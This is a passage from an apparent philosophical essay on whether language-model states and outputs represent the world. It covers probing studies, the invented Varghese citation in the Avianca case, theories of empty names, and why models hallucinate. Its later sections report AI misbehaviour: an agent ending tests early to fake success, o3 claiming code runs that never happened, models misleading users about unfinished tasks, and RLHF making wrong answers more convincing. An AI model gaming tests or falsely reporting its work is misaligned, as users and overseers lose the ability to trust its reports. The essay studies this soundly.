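Chalmers does not think the project must wait until philosophers agree on whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it arguably represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. Including them makes the project easier to start, but also means a successful thought log would not show that a chatbot thinks any more than a thermostat does.

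No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Editing and probing test only propositions researchers chose in advance. To train a probe, researchers must also know which propositions are true, which is easy for Othello but not for much of the real world. Edits can also fail to generalize. Chalmers notes that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower", which resembles the reversal curse.

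Another method finds concepts that nobody has listed beforehand. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to rewrite the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet using 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But Chalmers thinks there are far too many propositions for each to have its own unit. To build a log, researchers would need to find concepts and then determine how the model combines them.

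Feng, Steinhardt and Stuart Russell took a step in this direction in 2024. They used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and Feng and Steinhardt's tags to match the names to the countries. They could then derive propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from a text about several people. The method still needs a ready-made list of categories. It also does not distinguish belief from other attitudes, which Chalmers regards as a problem for probes generally.

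Even complete knowledge of a network's activations might not reveal what they are about. Externalists hold that this depends partly on a system's surroundings and history, so a log would need information about those too. Chalmers suggests that researchers could often use a description instead, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. He finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or about the world, but he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world.

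### Whether internal states represent the world

Levinstein, one of the critics of truth probes, is nevertheless optimistic about internal representation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that activations in language models refer to things and have truth conditions. They do not rely on a single theory of representation. They take five conditions from a range of theories and argue that language models meet them all:

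- Internal states carry information about the world, as the Othello probes show.
- These states affect what the model outputs.
- The model's reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. For example, the relations between a model's states for colour words resemble the relations between colours.
- They result from a process of selection, which in this case is training.

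This is a good strategy, because a critic cannot dismiss the conclusion just by preferring another of these theories. The interventions on tags and on Othello boards provide strong evidence for the second condition in particular. It would now be hard to argue that nothing inside a language model corresponds to the situation a text describes.

It is less clear that the conditions determine *what* the states represent. A state that carries information about an Othello board also carries information about the list of moves and about which moves are legal. The relations between north, east, south and west stay the same if we turn the compass by 90 degrees, so the structure of a model's states for these words cannot determine which one stands for north. Selection also leaves open what a state represents, as it does for the frog that snaps at flies. Training favoured states that helped to predict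 text, and we can describe such a state as representing either where people live or which words will come next.

One answer combines the conditions with the history of the words. Structure and use could then show that a state connects two things in a certain way, and the history of "Paris" could explain why one of them is Paris. But then part of the state's content derives from human language, as the output's content does.

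Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish representing the world from having beliefs and desires, which they think requires stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

### From an internal state to an output

Suppose a model has a state that represents Bob's living in Rome. Goldstein and Levinstein make clear that their claim is about such states, not the text a model produces, so it takes a further argument to show that the text is also about Bob. The natural argument is that the text gets its content from the state that causes it, much as a woman's remark that Bob lives in Rome expresses her belief that he does.

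The errors that Ravulapalli and colleagues studied count against this. In some of them, the activations contained the right pairing but the output gave the wrong one. The output was wrong because of what its words mean in English, whatever the activations represented. Someone could reply that another state, representing the wrong pairing, must have caused the output. But if our only reason to think this state represented the wrong pairing is that the output gave that pairing, we cannot then use the state to explain what the output means.

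A sentence does not need such a state either. Li and Webb's networks often gave correct answers without any general representation of roles, and a printed address list with no internal states can correctly record that Bob lives in Rome.

Internal states are more relevant to whether the *system* is connected to what the sentence states. Feng and Steinhardt exchanged two tags, which changed the city the model gave for Alice and the conclusions that depended on it. The output therefore reveals something about the model's state, rather as Bar-On thinks a vervet's call reveals the animal's fear. Unlike the call, the output also expresses a proposition in words. When that proposition matches the state because the state caused the output, it is reasonable to attribute some of the directedness to the system as well as to the language.

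Binding Bob to Rome still falls short of saying that Bob lives in Rome. A model would presumably need to bind them in the same way if the prompt began "Suppose that" or "Once upon a time", so binding does not show that the model takes the pairing to be a fact. A truth direction might help show this, but Marks and Tegmark looked for one in statements about well-known matters, such as the locations of cities, not in stories about Bob. And if an assertion requires someone to answer for it, as Brandom and Sambrotta hold, a probe cannot show that the system has asserted anything, because it can find a representation but not a commitment.

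In these experiments, "Paris" refers to a city, but "Alice" does not refer to any particular woman, because Feng and Steinhardt took the name from a list of short names. The model's state therefore cannot be about a real Alice, and at most it represents what the prompt states. The tags still worked, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have worked differently if Alice had been real.

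## An invented citation: statements about things that do not exist

The name "Alice" in the binding experiments does not refer to anyone, which did no harm because the prompts were only tests. But a lawyer who cites a court decision implies that the decision is real, and in 2023 two New York lawyers cited several that did not exist.

Their client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss his claim because he had missed the time limit. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this limit. Its output included *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). According to this citation, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 2019, and the decision starts on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal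 Reporter, a series of law reports.

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Castel reports that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the *Varghese* decision was not authentic. Its docket number belonged to a case about George Cornea, and the page cited for it belonged to *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different court had decided. When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decision, they filed a text that ChatGPT had generated. The text named three real judges as the panel. It began with the death of George Scaria Varghese and then turned to Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because the airline had overbooked it. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it output that the case "does indeed exist". Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

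The generated text cites other decisions in turn, and these go wrong in different ways:

| Citation in the generated text | What exists |
|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | No such decision. *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* is on that page. |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 | No such decision there, but the Supreme Court decided a case with this name, reported at 516 U.S. 217. |
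| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 | A real decision with the right citation. It is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss bankruptcy stays. |

The claim about *Rimstat* is an ordinary false claim about a real decision, and anyone who reads the decision can see that it does not support the point. *Holliday* and *Varghese* do not exist, so there are no decisions to read. Avianca's lawyers noticed the difference and put the names of the missing cases in quotation marks, to separate them from real cases that Mata's lawyers had cited for the wrong point.

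### Four theories of names without bearers

Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence "*Varghese* held that bankruptcy pauses the time limit" is false, true, neither, or not even a statement.

In "On Sense and Reference" (1892) Frege distinguished the thing a name stands for from the name's sense, the way it presents that thing. His example of a name that probably has a sense but stands for nothing is "Odysseus". Someone who reads that Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while asleep grasps a thought, but if there was no Odysseus, the thought is neither true nor false. Likewise, the reader would understand the sentence about *Varghese*, but it would have no truth value. This is an uncomfortable result for a court, because a lawyer who swore to the sentence would have sworn to nothing false. Frege regarded such names as a defect of ordinary language. In notes from 1897 he was harsher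 and called what these sentences express "mock thoughts", which belong in fiction.

Russell's answer, in "On Denoting" (1905), was that the sentence is false. He took ordinary names to be abbreviated descriptions, and he analysed descriptions as claims about how many things fit them. Let *Vx* mean that *x* is a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and let *Hx* mean that *x* holds that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The sentence then means:

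∃*x* (*Vx* ∧ ∀*y* (*Vy* → *y* = *x*) ∧ *Hx*)

In words, the claim is that there is exactly one such decision, and it holds that bankruptcy pauses the limit. This is false because there is no such decision. The analysis also explains why it is risky for an opponent to say "*Varghese* did not hold that." The sentence can mean that the whole claim is false, which is correct, or that there is exactly one such decision and it held something else, which is also false. "*Varghese* does not exist" means only that nothing fits the description, so the judge can say it without referring to the missing case.

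For Meinong, a thing can have properties whether or not it exists. The golden mountain is golden and a mountain, though there isn't one. On this view, "Varghese" stands for a decision that does not exist but did hold that bankruptcy pauses the limit, because the output characterised it that way. The sentence is therefore true, which seems the worst available verdict. Russell objected that Meinong would also have to say that the *existent* golden mountain exists. ChatGPT's second answer raises the same problem, because it characterised *Varghese* as existing. Meinong replied that a thing can be existent without existing, but Russell could see no difference between the two. Castel does not need Meinong's theory to describe what "Varghese" discusses, because he is describing a generated text, which does exist.

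Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), held that understanding an ordinary name requires thinking of its bearer in particular. If the name has no bearer, there is no such thought, and anyone who seems to have one is under an illusion. If "Varghese" is a name of this kind, the sentence states nothing, and Schwartz only seemed to understand it. But Evans also recognised "descriptive names". If someone announces that "Julius" will stand for whoever invented the zip, people can understand "Julius" even if nobody invented the zip, and "Julius was English" would then be false.

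Russell's treatment of names as descriptions suits a citation better than it suits most names, because a citation is already close to a description. Kripke's objection to this treatment has little force for *Varghese*, because no earlier use of the name leads back to a court decision.

*Zicherman* is harder to classify. If the name in the generated text is short for the citation given there, it refers to nothing. If the name's history determines what it refers to, it may refer to the Supreme Court's decision, in which case the text gives the wrong court, year and page for a real case. There is some evidence of such a history, since the real and invented citations have the same volume number, 516. The real and invented citations for another case in the text, *In re BDC 56 LLC*, also start with the same number, 330. So whether an output invents an object or misdescribes a real one can depend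 on which theory of names is right.

*Denotation Without Answerability* (2026), by the blogger anotherpanacea, applies Meinong and Russell to *Matter of Bourguignon*, another non-existent case, which a lawyer named Lee cited in a brief. The essay considers the worry that such a citation has not failed to denote, because there was never anything for it to denote. It leans towards Russell, and adds that the citation had the form lawyers use to locate authorities, so it could guide what people did before anyone found out that the case did not exist.

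Something can guide what people do without stating anything. A dog, for example, will run after a stick that its owner only pretended to throw. But the court's search for *Varghese* was more specific. People looked in volume 925 at page 1339 and asked one particular clerk, which makes sense only if the citation stated that a decision was there.

The essay mainly argues that a model without tools can produce language about things, but nothing in the world can correct its claims before they reach a reader. The lawyer was answerable for *Bourguignon* because her profession had procedures for checking, and she skipped them. This seems right, but anotherpanacea uses "denotation" both for the relation between a name and what it stands for and for the relation between a sentence and what would make it true. A sentence that cites an invented case may still have a truth condition even though the case's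 name stands for nothing.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Court records show that *Varghese* does not exist. It is a separate question whether anything inside a model registers that a name is unfamiliar.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a thing as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then broke the model's activations down into units, much as Anthropic's researchers did to find the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. One unit responded to familiar names of all four types, such as "12 Angry Men". Another responded to unfamiliar names, such as "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

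To test what these units do, the researchers asked a version of the model trained for conversation 100 questions about unknown things. When they amplified the unfamiliar-name unit, the model almost always declined to answer, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous player. Refusals became slightly rarer when they amplified the familiar-name unit, and much rarer when they removed the unfamiliar-name direction from the model's weights. Without intervention, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when they amplified the familiar-name unit.

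The units also affected how the model retrieved facts. Some parts of the network carry information from a name to the place where the answer begins. When the researchers amplified the unfamiliar-name unit, these parts drew less on the name, even if it was well known. The effects were weaker in a larger version of the model.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unfamiliar-name units tended to respond to them. So the units seem to register whether the model can recall anything about a name, not whether the name refers to something that exists.

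Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates units that suppress this default, and the model outputs that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated those units, the model output fairly consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

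The same thing can happen without any intervention. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the units for familiar names and known answers were weakly active. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked about a less well-known researcher.

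So a name can be familiar to a model that lacks the facts needed to answer a question about the person named. The name "Karpathy" was familiar, and this seems to have been enough to trigger an answer that needed a further fact. The evidence is limited, because the researchers had to change the units far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name units did not stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

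It is also unclear how much of this applies to *Varghese*. Schwartz first asked for cases without naming any, so there was no name to recognise. Perhaps a familiar topic, such as airline law, can suppress a refusal as a familiar name does. He later asked whether *Varghese* was real. If he asked in the same conversation, the name was by then familiar in another way, because ChatGPT had already output it. Nobody has examined the network's activations for that exchange.

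### Whether the outputs are bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, think we should call such outputs "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT cannot be concerned with truth, and that its designers made it to produce text that *looks* as if it could be true or false. They distinguish a weaker kind of bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from a stronger kind, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to. They think ChatGPT's outputs clearly meet the weaker definition.

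Frankfurt's definition is closer to the stronger kind. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his remark that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about his enterprise. A system without intentions cannot try to deceive anyone, so the weaker definition drops a condition Frankfurt thought essential.

Indifference describes some outputs well. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it output an answer and a claim to have calculated it, but they found no trace of a calculation. The answer that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" looks similar. But the experiments on familiar names show that some models are sensitive to whether they can answer, which is less than concern for truth but more than complete indifference. Ferrando and colleagues also found a unit that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. If one wrong answer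 were compared with one right answer, the unit would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the label does not explain the errors. If nothing in ChatGPT is concerned with truth, then its output "Paris is the capital of France" is bullshit too. Frankfurt would accept this, since he held that bullshit need not be false. But we still need to explain why that output is reliable and the one about *Varghese* was not.

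### Why models guess

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns the first round of training. They prove that generating correct sentences is at least as hard as telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Suppose we use the model's probabilities to sort a mixture of sentences, half of them valid and half random errors. Let *m* be the share that it sorts wrongly. Then the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

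2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous sentences. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. So if a model would sort 10% of the sentences wrongly, about 20% of its outputs will be errors, or more.

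Models learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns. Birthdays that appear only once in the training text are a sign that many others do not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model at this stage to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This is not a problem for facts that appear very often, such as the capital of France.

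A model could avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know", and developers do train models to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so any guess is at least as good as "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score is then

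*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and should say that it doesn't know.

This theory fits birthdays better than it fits *Varghese*. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but a made-up case name with a volume and page number has almost none. The usual scoring does not penalize the invention, so the theory explains why training might not discourage it, but not why training would reward it. Marcus, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, has a simpler explanation for the form of such outputs. He compares them with Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made text, and points out that models do not check facts. A legal citation has very regular blanks, but filling in blanks does not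 explain why a model would decline to answer about Michael Batkin.

The two accounts of fabrication are partly compatible. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, and a bluffing student is a fair example of a bullshitter. If they are right, bad grading partly explains why chatbots bullshit, and better grading should make them do it less. That would not refute Hicks and colleagues, because a system can become more accurate without caring about truth, as a recalibrated thermometer does. But a model's indifference to truth would then be a poor guide to when it will be wrong.

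### Whether error presupposes a statement

A generated sentence that cites an invented case can still be about the world. If it stated nothing, it could not be false, as the old puzzle about false statements suggested. The claim about *Rimstat* is an error because it is about a particular decision and attributes to it something the decision does not contain.

Not everything researchers count as an error supports this argument. For Kalai and colleagues, an error is any plausible string outside the set of valid ones, and their examples include "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which is misspelled rather than false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory had no notion of truth. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it outputs a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. A string can be an error in these senses without stating anything.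 But to say that ChatGPT got a birthday wrong, we have to know what the sentence states and whose birthday it is about.

*Varghese* is the difficult case because, on Evans's theory, a sentence using the name might state nothing. But the output also indicated that volume 925 has a decision of the Eleventh Circuit on page 1339, and the longer text named Judge Adalberto Jordan as the decision's author. The volume, the court and the judge are all real, and both claims can be made without the name "Varghese". Both are false, and Evans could agree that they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the output stated either claim, but they would say the same of a correct citation.

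An alarm call may be directed at a leopard without stating anything about it. An invented citation is nearly the reverse, because it states enough for a clerk to check and find false, but the decision it seems to be about does not exist.

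## "All tests pass": reports by systems that can check

The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit could look for *Varghese*, while ChatGPT could only output more text about it. Many newer systems can check some of what they output. A coding agent, for example, is a language model connected to a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Suppose a user asks one to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout code, and it later outputs "All tests pass." The tests are short programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the right answers. One might check that items costing £3 and £4 come to £7.

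A chatbot with no access to the files could output "All tests pass", just as a system that can check could. The words would mean the same in English, and would be false in both cases if a test failed, but they would have different causes.

### From a test result to a sentence

The agent's sentence comes about in five steps:

1. The model outputs a command to run the tests, and the surrounding program carries it out.
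2. The computer runs the checkout code, and each test compares a result with the expected one.
3. The testing software prints a summary, such as "48 passed" or "47 passed, 1 failed".
4. The surrounding program adds this summary to the model's input.
5. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and these make "All tests pass" much more likely after "48 passed" than after "1 failed".

If the code gave £8 instead of £7, the summary would be different, and normally the agent's sentence would be too. The chatbot's sentence doesn't depend on the code's behaviour in this way. After describing a fix, people often write that the tests pass, so the chatbot is likely to produce those words there. If the code is in the prompt, the chatbot's output may still have some connection with whether the code works, since an experienced programmer can also guess this from reading it. In that case,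 the chatbot would be predicting that the tests pass, although its sentence is worded as a report.

The testing software printed "1 failed" because the checkout code gave the wrong total. Nobody wrote it to describe the code. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, which denies that models get from words to the world, describes them as working in a "quoted environment". One could argue that the agent never leaves this environment, since a test summary is also text. But a programmer who reads the same summary is also relying on text, and we would say that she had checked the code.

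An agent can also check less than it reports. "All tests" normally means every test in the project, so if the agent ran only the tests in one folder, its report goes beyond its evidence even if it happens to be true.

### Two agents and a thousand runs

Suppose that a project's tests pass 70 times in every 100 runs. Agent A outputs "All tests pass" 95 times in 100, whatever the result. Agent B outputs it 98 times in 100 when the tests pass, and only twice in 100 when any of them fail. Over 1,000 runs, we should expect these numbers:

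| | "All tests pass" when they do (700 runs) | "All tests pass" when they don't (300 runs) | Share of these reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 665 | 285 | 70% |
| Agent B | 686 | 6 | 99% |

Before reading either report, a user should think it 70% likely that the tests passed, and reading A's report should not change her estimate. Most of A's reports are true, but only because the tests usually pass. B's report raises the probability to 99%, and when B does not output the sentence, the probability falls to about 5%.

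Information theory puts a number on this difference. Let *T* be the test result and *R* the report. The information that the report carries about the result is

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *H*(*T*) is the user's uncertainty about the result before she reads the report, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is her average uncertainty afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With a 70% pass rate, *H*(*T*) is about 0.88 bits. A's report leaves all of this uncertainty in place and so carries no information about the tests. B's report leaves only about 0.13 bits, so it carries about 0.75.

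The American philosopher Fred Dretske set a stricter standard in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. B would fail this standard because of its six false reports, but so would almost every human witness.

The difference between A and B doesn't show that only B's sentence is about the tests. Suppose an Agent C has the two reports reversed, so that it outputs "All tests pass" exactly when B would not. C's output carries as much information as B's, and a user who discovered the reversal could rely on it just as much. Yet about 95% of C's reports that all tests pass would be false, so something other than the information carried must determine what the sentence states.

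Agent A's case supports the same conclusion. Its sentence carries no information about the tests, but 285 of its reports are false, so they must state something. B's report carries information about many things it does not state, such as that the computer was on and had enough memory to finish the run.

### What a sign is supposed to correspond to

Some philosophers think function provides what information lacks. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, since animals have hearts today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. Millikan explains the content of signs such as the hen's food call in a similar way. In her theory, a sign is about whatever it must correspond to for its users to succeed in the way that explains why such signs have persisted.

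Another of her examples is the honeybee's dance. The angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and its duration to the distance. Bees that watch the dance fly where it directs them, and they find nectar only if the dance matches its location. A dance that sends them to an empty field is therefore wrong, even if it corresponds to whatever misled the dancer.

Millikan thinks words persist for similar reasons. People keep using sentences like "The tests pass" because hearers often get true beliefs from them, which is useful to both speakers and hearers. A particular sentence has the function of giving hearers true beliefs even if the speaker is lying or nobody hears it.

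Grindrod applies this theory to language models. On his view, a sentence gets its meaning from its history of use, and whoever produces it need not have anything in mind. An ant's trail in the shape of "All tests pass" has no meaning, because people's past use of those words does not help explain the trail. That use does help explain a model's output, because the training text records people using words for their purposes, and training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led them to use those words.

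Grindrod denies that this is true of a bigram model, a simple program that picks each word based only on the one before it. He thinks it captures too little of why people used the words. But it is hard to say which programs capture enough, since a bigram model also outputs "pass" after "tests" because people have found it useful to write that tests pass.

On Grindrod's account, the agent's report and the chatbot's have the same function and truth condition, and so do the reports of A, B and C. It therefore explains how all of these reports can be false, but not why a user should trust B.

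*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that this account cannot justify attributing mental properties to a model, because it leaves open whether the model uses the correspondence *intentionally*. Grindrod would probably agree. He turned to theories of language because he thinks models are unlikely to meet the conditions for mental content. The paper describes him as relying on a mapping between a model's internal states and the world, but he takes from Millikan a mapping between a sentence and a state of affairs. Millikan's mapping makes the objection easier to accept, since "All tests pass" would correspond to the tests' passing regardless of what happened inside the system.

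Theories that rely on history face a well-known objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that this "Swampman" has the right internal organisation but lacks the history that fixes content on these theories. Suppose a faulty disk produced, by chance, a file identical to Agent B's weights. The resulting agent would report test results as reliably as B does, but on a strict historical theory its internal states would not be about anything.

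In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, a system can get functions from learning, or from persisting because of what it does, as well as from evolution. The accidental agent would have no functions at first, but it could gain some if programmers kept using it because its reports were accurate.

### The vector grounding problem

Grindrod's account is about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's internal states, and the outputs they help cause, can be about the world without depending on human interpreters. The problem goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters would lead only to more strings. Harnad thought the symbols in older AI systems had the same problem. A language model uses vectors instead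 of symbols, but it seems to face the same problem because it computes those vectors from other vectors.

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. For the word "dog", they would be:

- **Referential grounding** connects the word, or a state inside the system, with actual dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it with representations of how dogs look, sound and feel.
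- **Relational grounding** connects it with other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative grounding** is what two speakers do to make sure that they understand each other's use of it.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it with stored information about dogs, such as entries in a database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to further representations, and we would still need to explain what those are about. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog, for example, doesn't explain why the image is about dogs.

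An agent that reads the summary of a new test run has more than epistemic grounding, even though it looks something up in a text, because the summary depends on the state of the code itself. If someone broke the code this morning, a new run would not give the same summary, but a database entry reading "48 passed" would stay the same.

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than this dependence for referential grounding. The system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. For example, evolution selected some neurons in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Smoke cannot misrepresent fire, because nothing selected it for carrying information.

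*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers another possible source of content, a match between the structure of a model's states and the structure of part of the world. It concludes that a match alone is insufficient, but that models trained only on text may still represent the world in this way. As Millière and Buckner explain, the system's success must also depend on the match. For example, an agent's states might mirror which tests depend on which files. If disturbing this structure made the agent edit the wrong file, its success would depend partly on the match.

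Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their argument in a 2026 blog post. A commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also adjust the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers so that those states guide the machine successfully, and asks what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that there need not be one. They claim only that some of a model's states have content, and they deny that this implies a mind, consciousness or an understanding of language. If a controller's states also represent a boiler's temperature, that does little harm to their theory, though it shows how modest their conclusion is.

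### What training selects for

If content depends on selection, we need to know what each stage of training rewards.

In pretraining, a network learns to predict text that people have written. This text includes many test summaries followed by accurate comments, so a network that tracks "1 failed" will better predict "one test still fails". Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that prediction alone can sometimes select for states that track whatever generates the data, and they find this most plausible in narrow formal domains such as board games. Test summaries are similarly regular. But programmers also write notes such as "Fixed the rounding error, all tests pass" without including a summary. To predict these notes, a network only needs to learn that people tend to write them. Pretraining therefore selects for likely text, and a report can be likely even when nothing in the input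 supports it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on the later training that turns a network into a chatbot. Developers train chatbots partly for accuracy, which depends on the world. So when this training preserves a state because it helps the model give true answers, the state may acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that pretraining gives models representations of which words occur together, and that later training redirects these to the *beliefs* people express in texts and ratings. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, also maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. The difference between beliefs and facts matters for test reports because a rater who cannot run the tests will approve of a false report she believes as much as a true one.

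In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on people's ratings. They asked people to judge the models' answers within a time limit. The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a long passage and by 18% for programming problems.

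Human feedback thus selects for text that raters approve of, but their approval can depend on the facts. A rater who ran the tests herself would reward true reports and penalise false ones. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how often raters' beliefs are false during training, and this varies by task.

Grindrod has a different doubt. He finds it odd that a relatively minor further stage of training should decide whether models have contentful states at all, since pretrained models already produce impressive text. But a thing can gain a function without changing much. A stone becomes a doorstop when someone starts using it to hold a door open, even though the stone doesn't change.

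Developers also use rewards that a program calculates. To train DeepSeek-R1 (2025), DeepSeek used programs that checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran generated code on test cases. The reward for a particular answer therefore didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about it. When an agent learns in this way and can see test results as it works, training should favour internal states that track those results. An agent that treated "1 failed" as a pass would stop too early and lose the reward, while one that tracked *which* test had failed could use that information to fix the code. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, this is a better case for content about the world than a chatbot's answer about Paris.

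However, such a reward usually depends on the code and not on the agent's final report. An agent whose code passes gets the reward whatever it reports, and an agent that honestly reports a failure gets none. So this training could give an internal state the function of tracking test results without giving the report the function of matching them. To select for true reports, developers would have to compare the reports with the test results.

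The reward may not even select for working code. In "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior" (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe an agent that learned to end the testing program early, with an exit code that signals success, without running all the tests. An agent could also delete the only failing test, which would make "All tests pass" true of the tests that remained. In standard logic, the sentence is true even of a project that has no tests, because no test in it fails.

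These shortcuts also make it harder to determine what an agent's states are about. A state that training favoured because it led to rewards might represent that the tests pass, or only that the grader will accept the work. Both are true in the same cases until the agent finds a way to satisfy the grader with code that does not work. The same problem arises for the frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at bees, but with an agent we can often find out exactly what the training program rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents that do not match human concepts, and "what the grader will accept" may be a mild example.

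### Reports of work that never happened

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published "Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model". OpenAI had trained o3 to produce a long series of reasoning steps before answering. The version Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but its outputs frequently stated that it had run some. In one conversation, it gave the user a supposedly prime number and described testing it with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, its reply attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation, its output stated that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT".

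Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in OpenAI's other models, and suggested several causes. One is that a reward for correct answers gives a model no incentive to describe its methods truthfully. Another is that the system removed the model's reasoning from its input after each answer, so the model had no record of it if the user later asked how it had reached the answer. The model was then rather like Agent A, since its account of its work might sound right but did not depend on what it had done.

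OpenAI measured similar failures for the GPT-5 system card (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. It gave models coding tasks that they could not complete, for example because they had no network access, and checked whether they misled the user about what they had done. o3 misled the user in about 47% of cases, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 in about 17%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks, rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them.

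This is close to a reward for true reports, and the lower rate suggests it had some effect, though GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways. Newer models have replaced both, so neither figure shows how often current agents make false reports. But o3's failures show that a model can be very good at writing working code but much less good at reporting on it.

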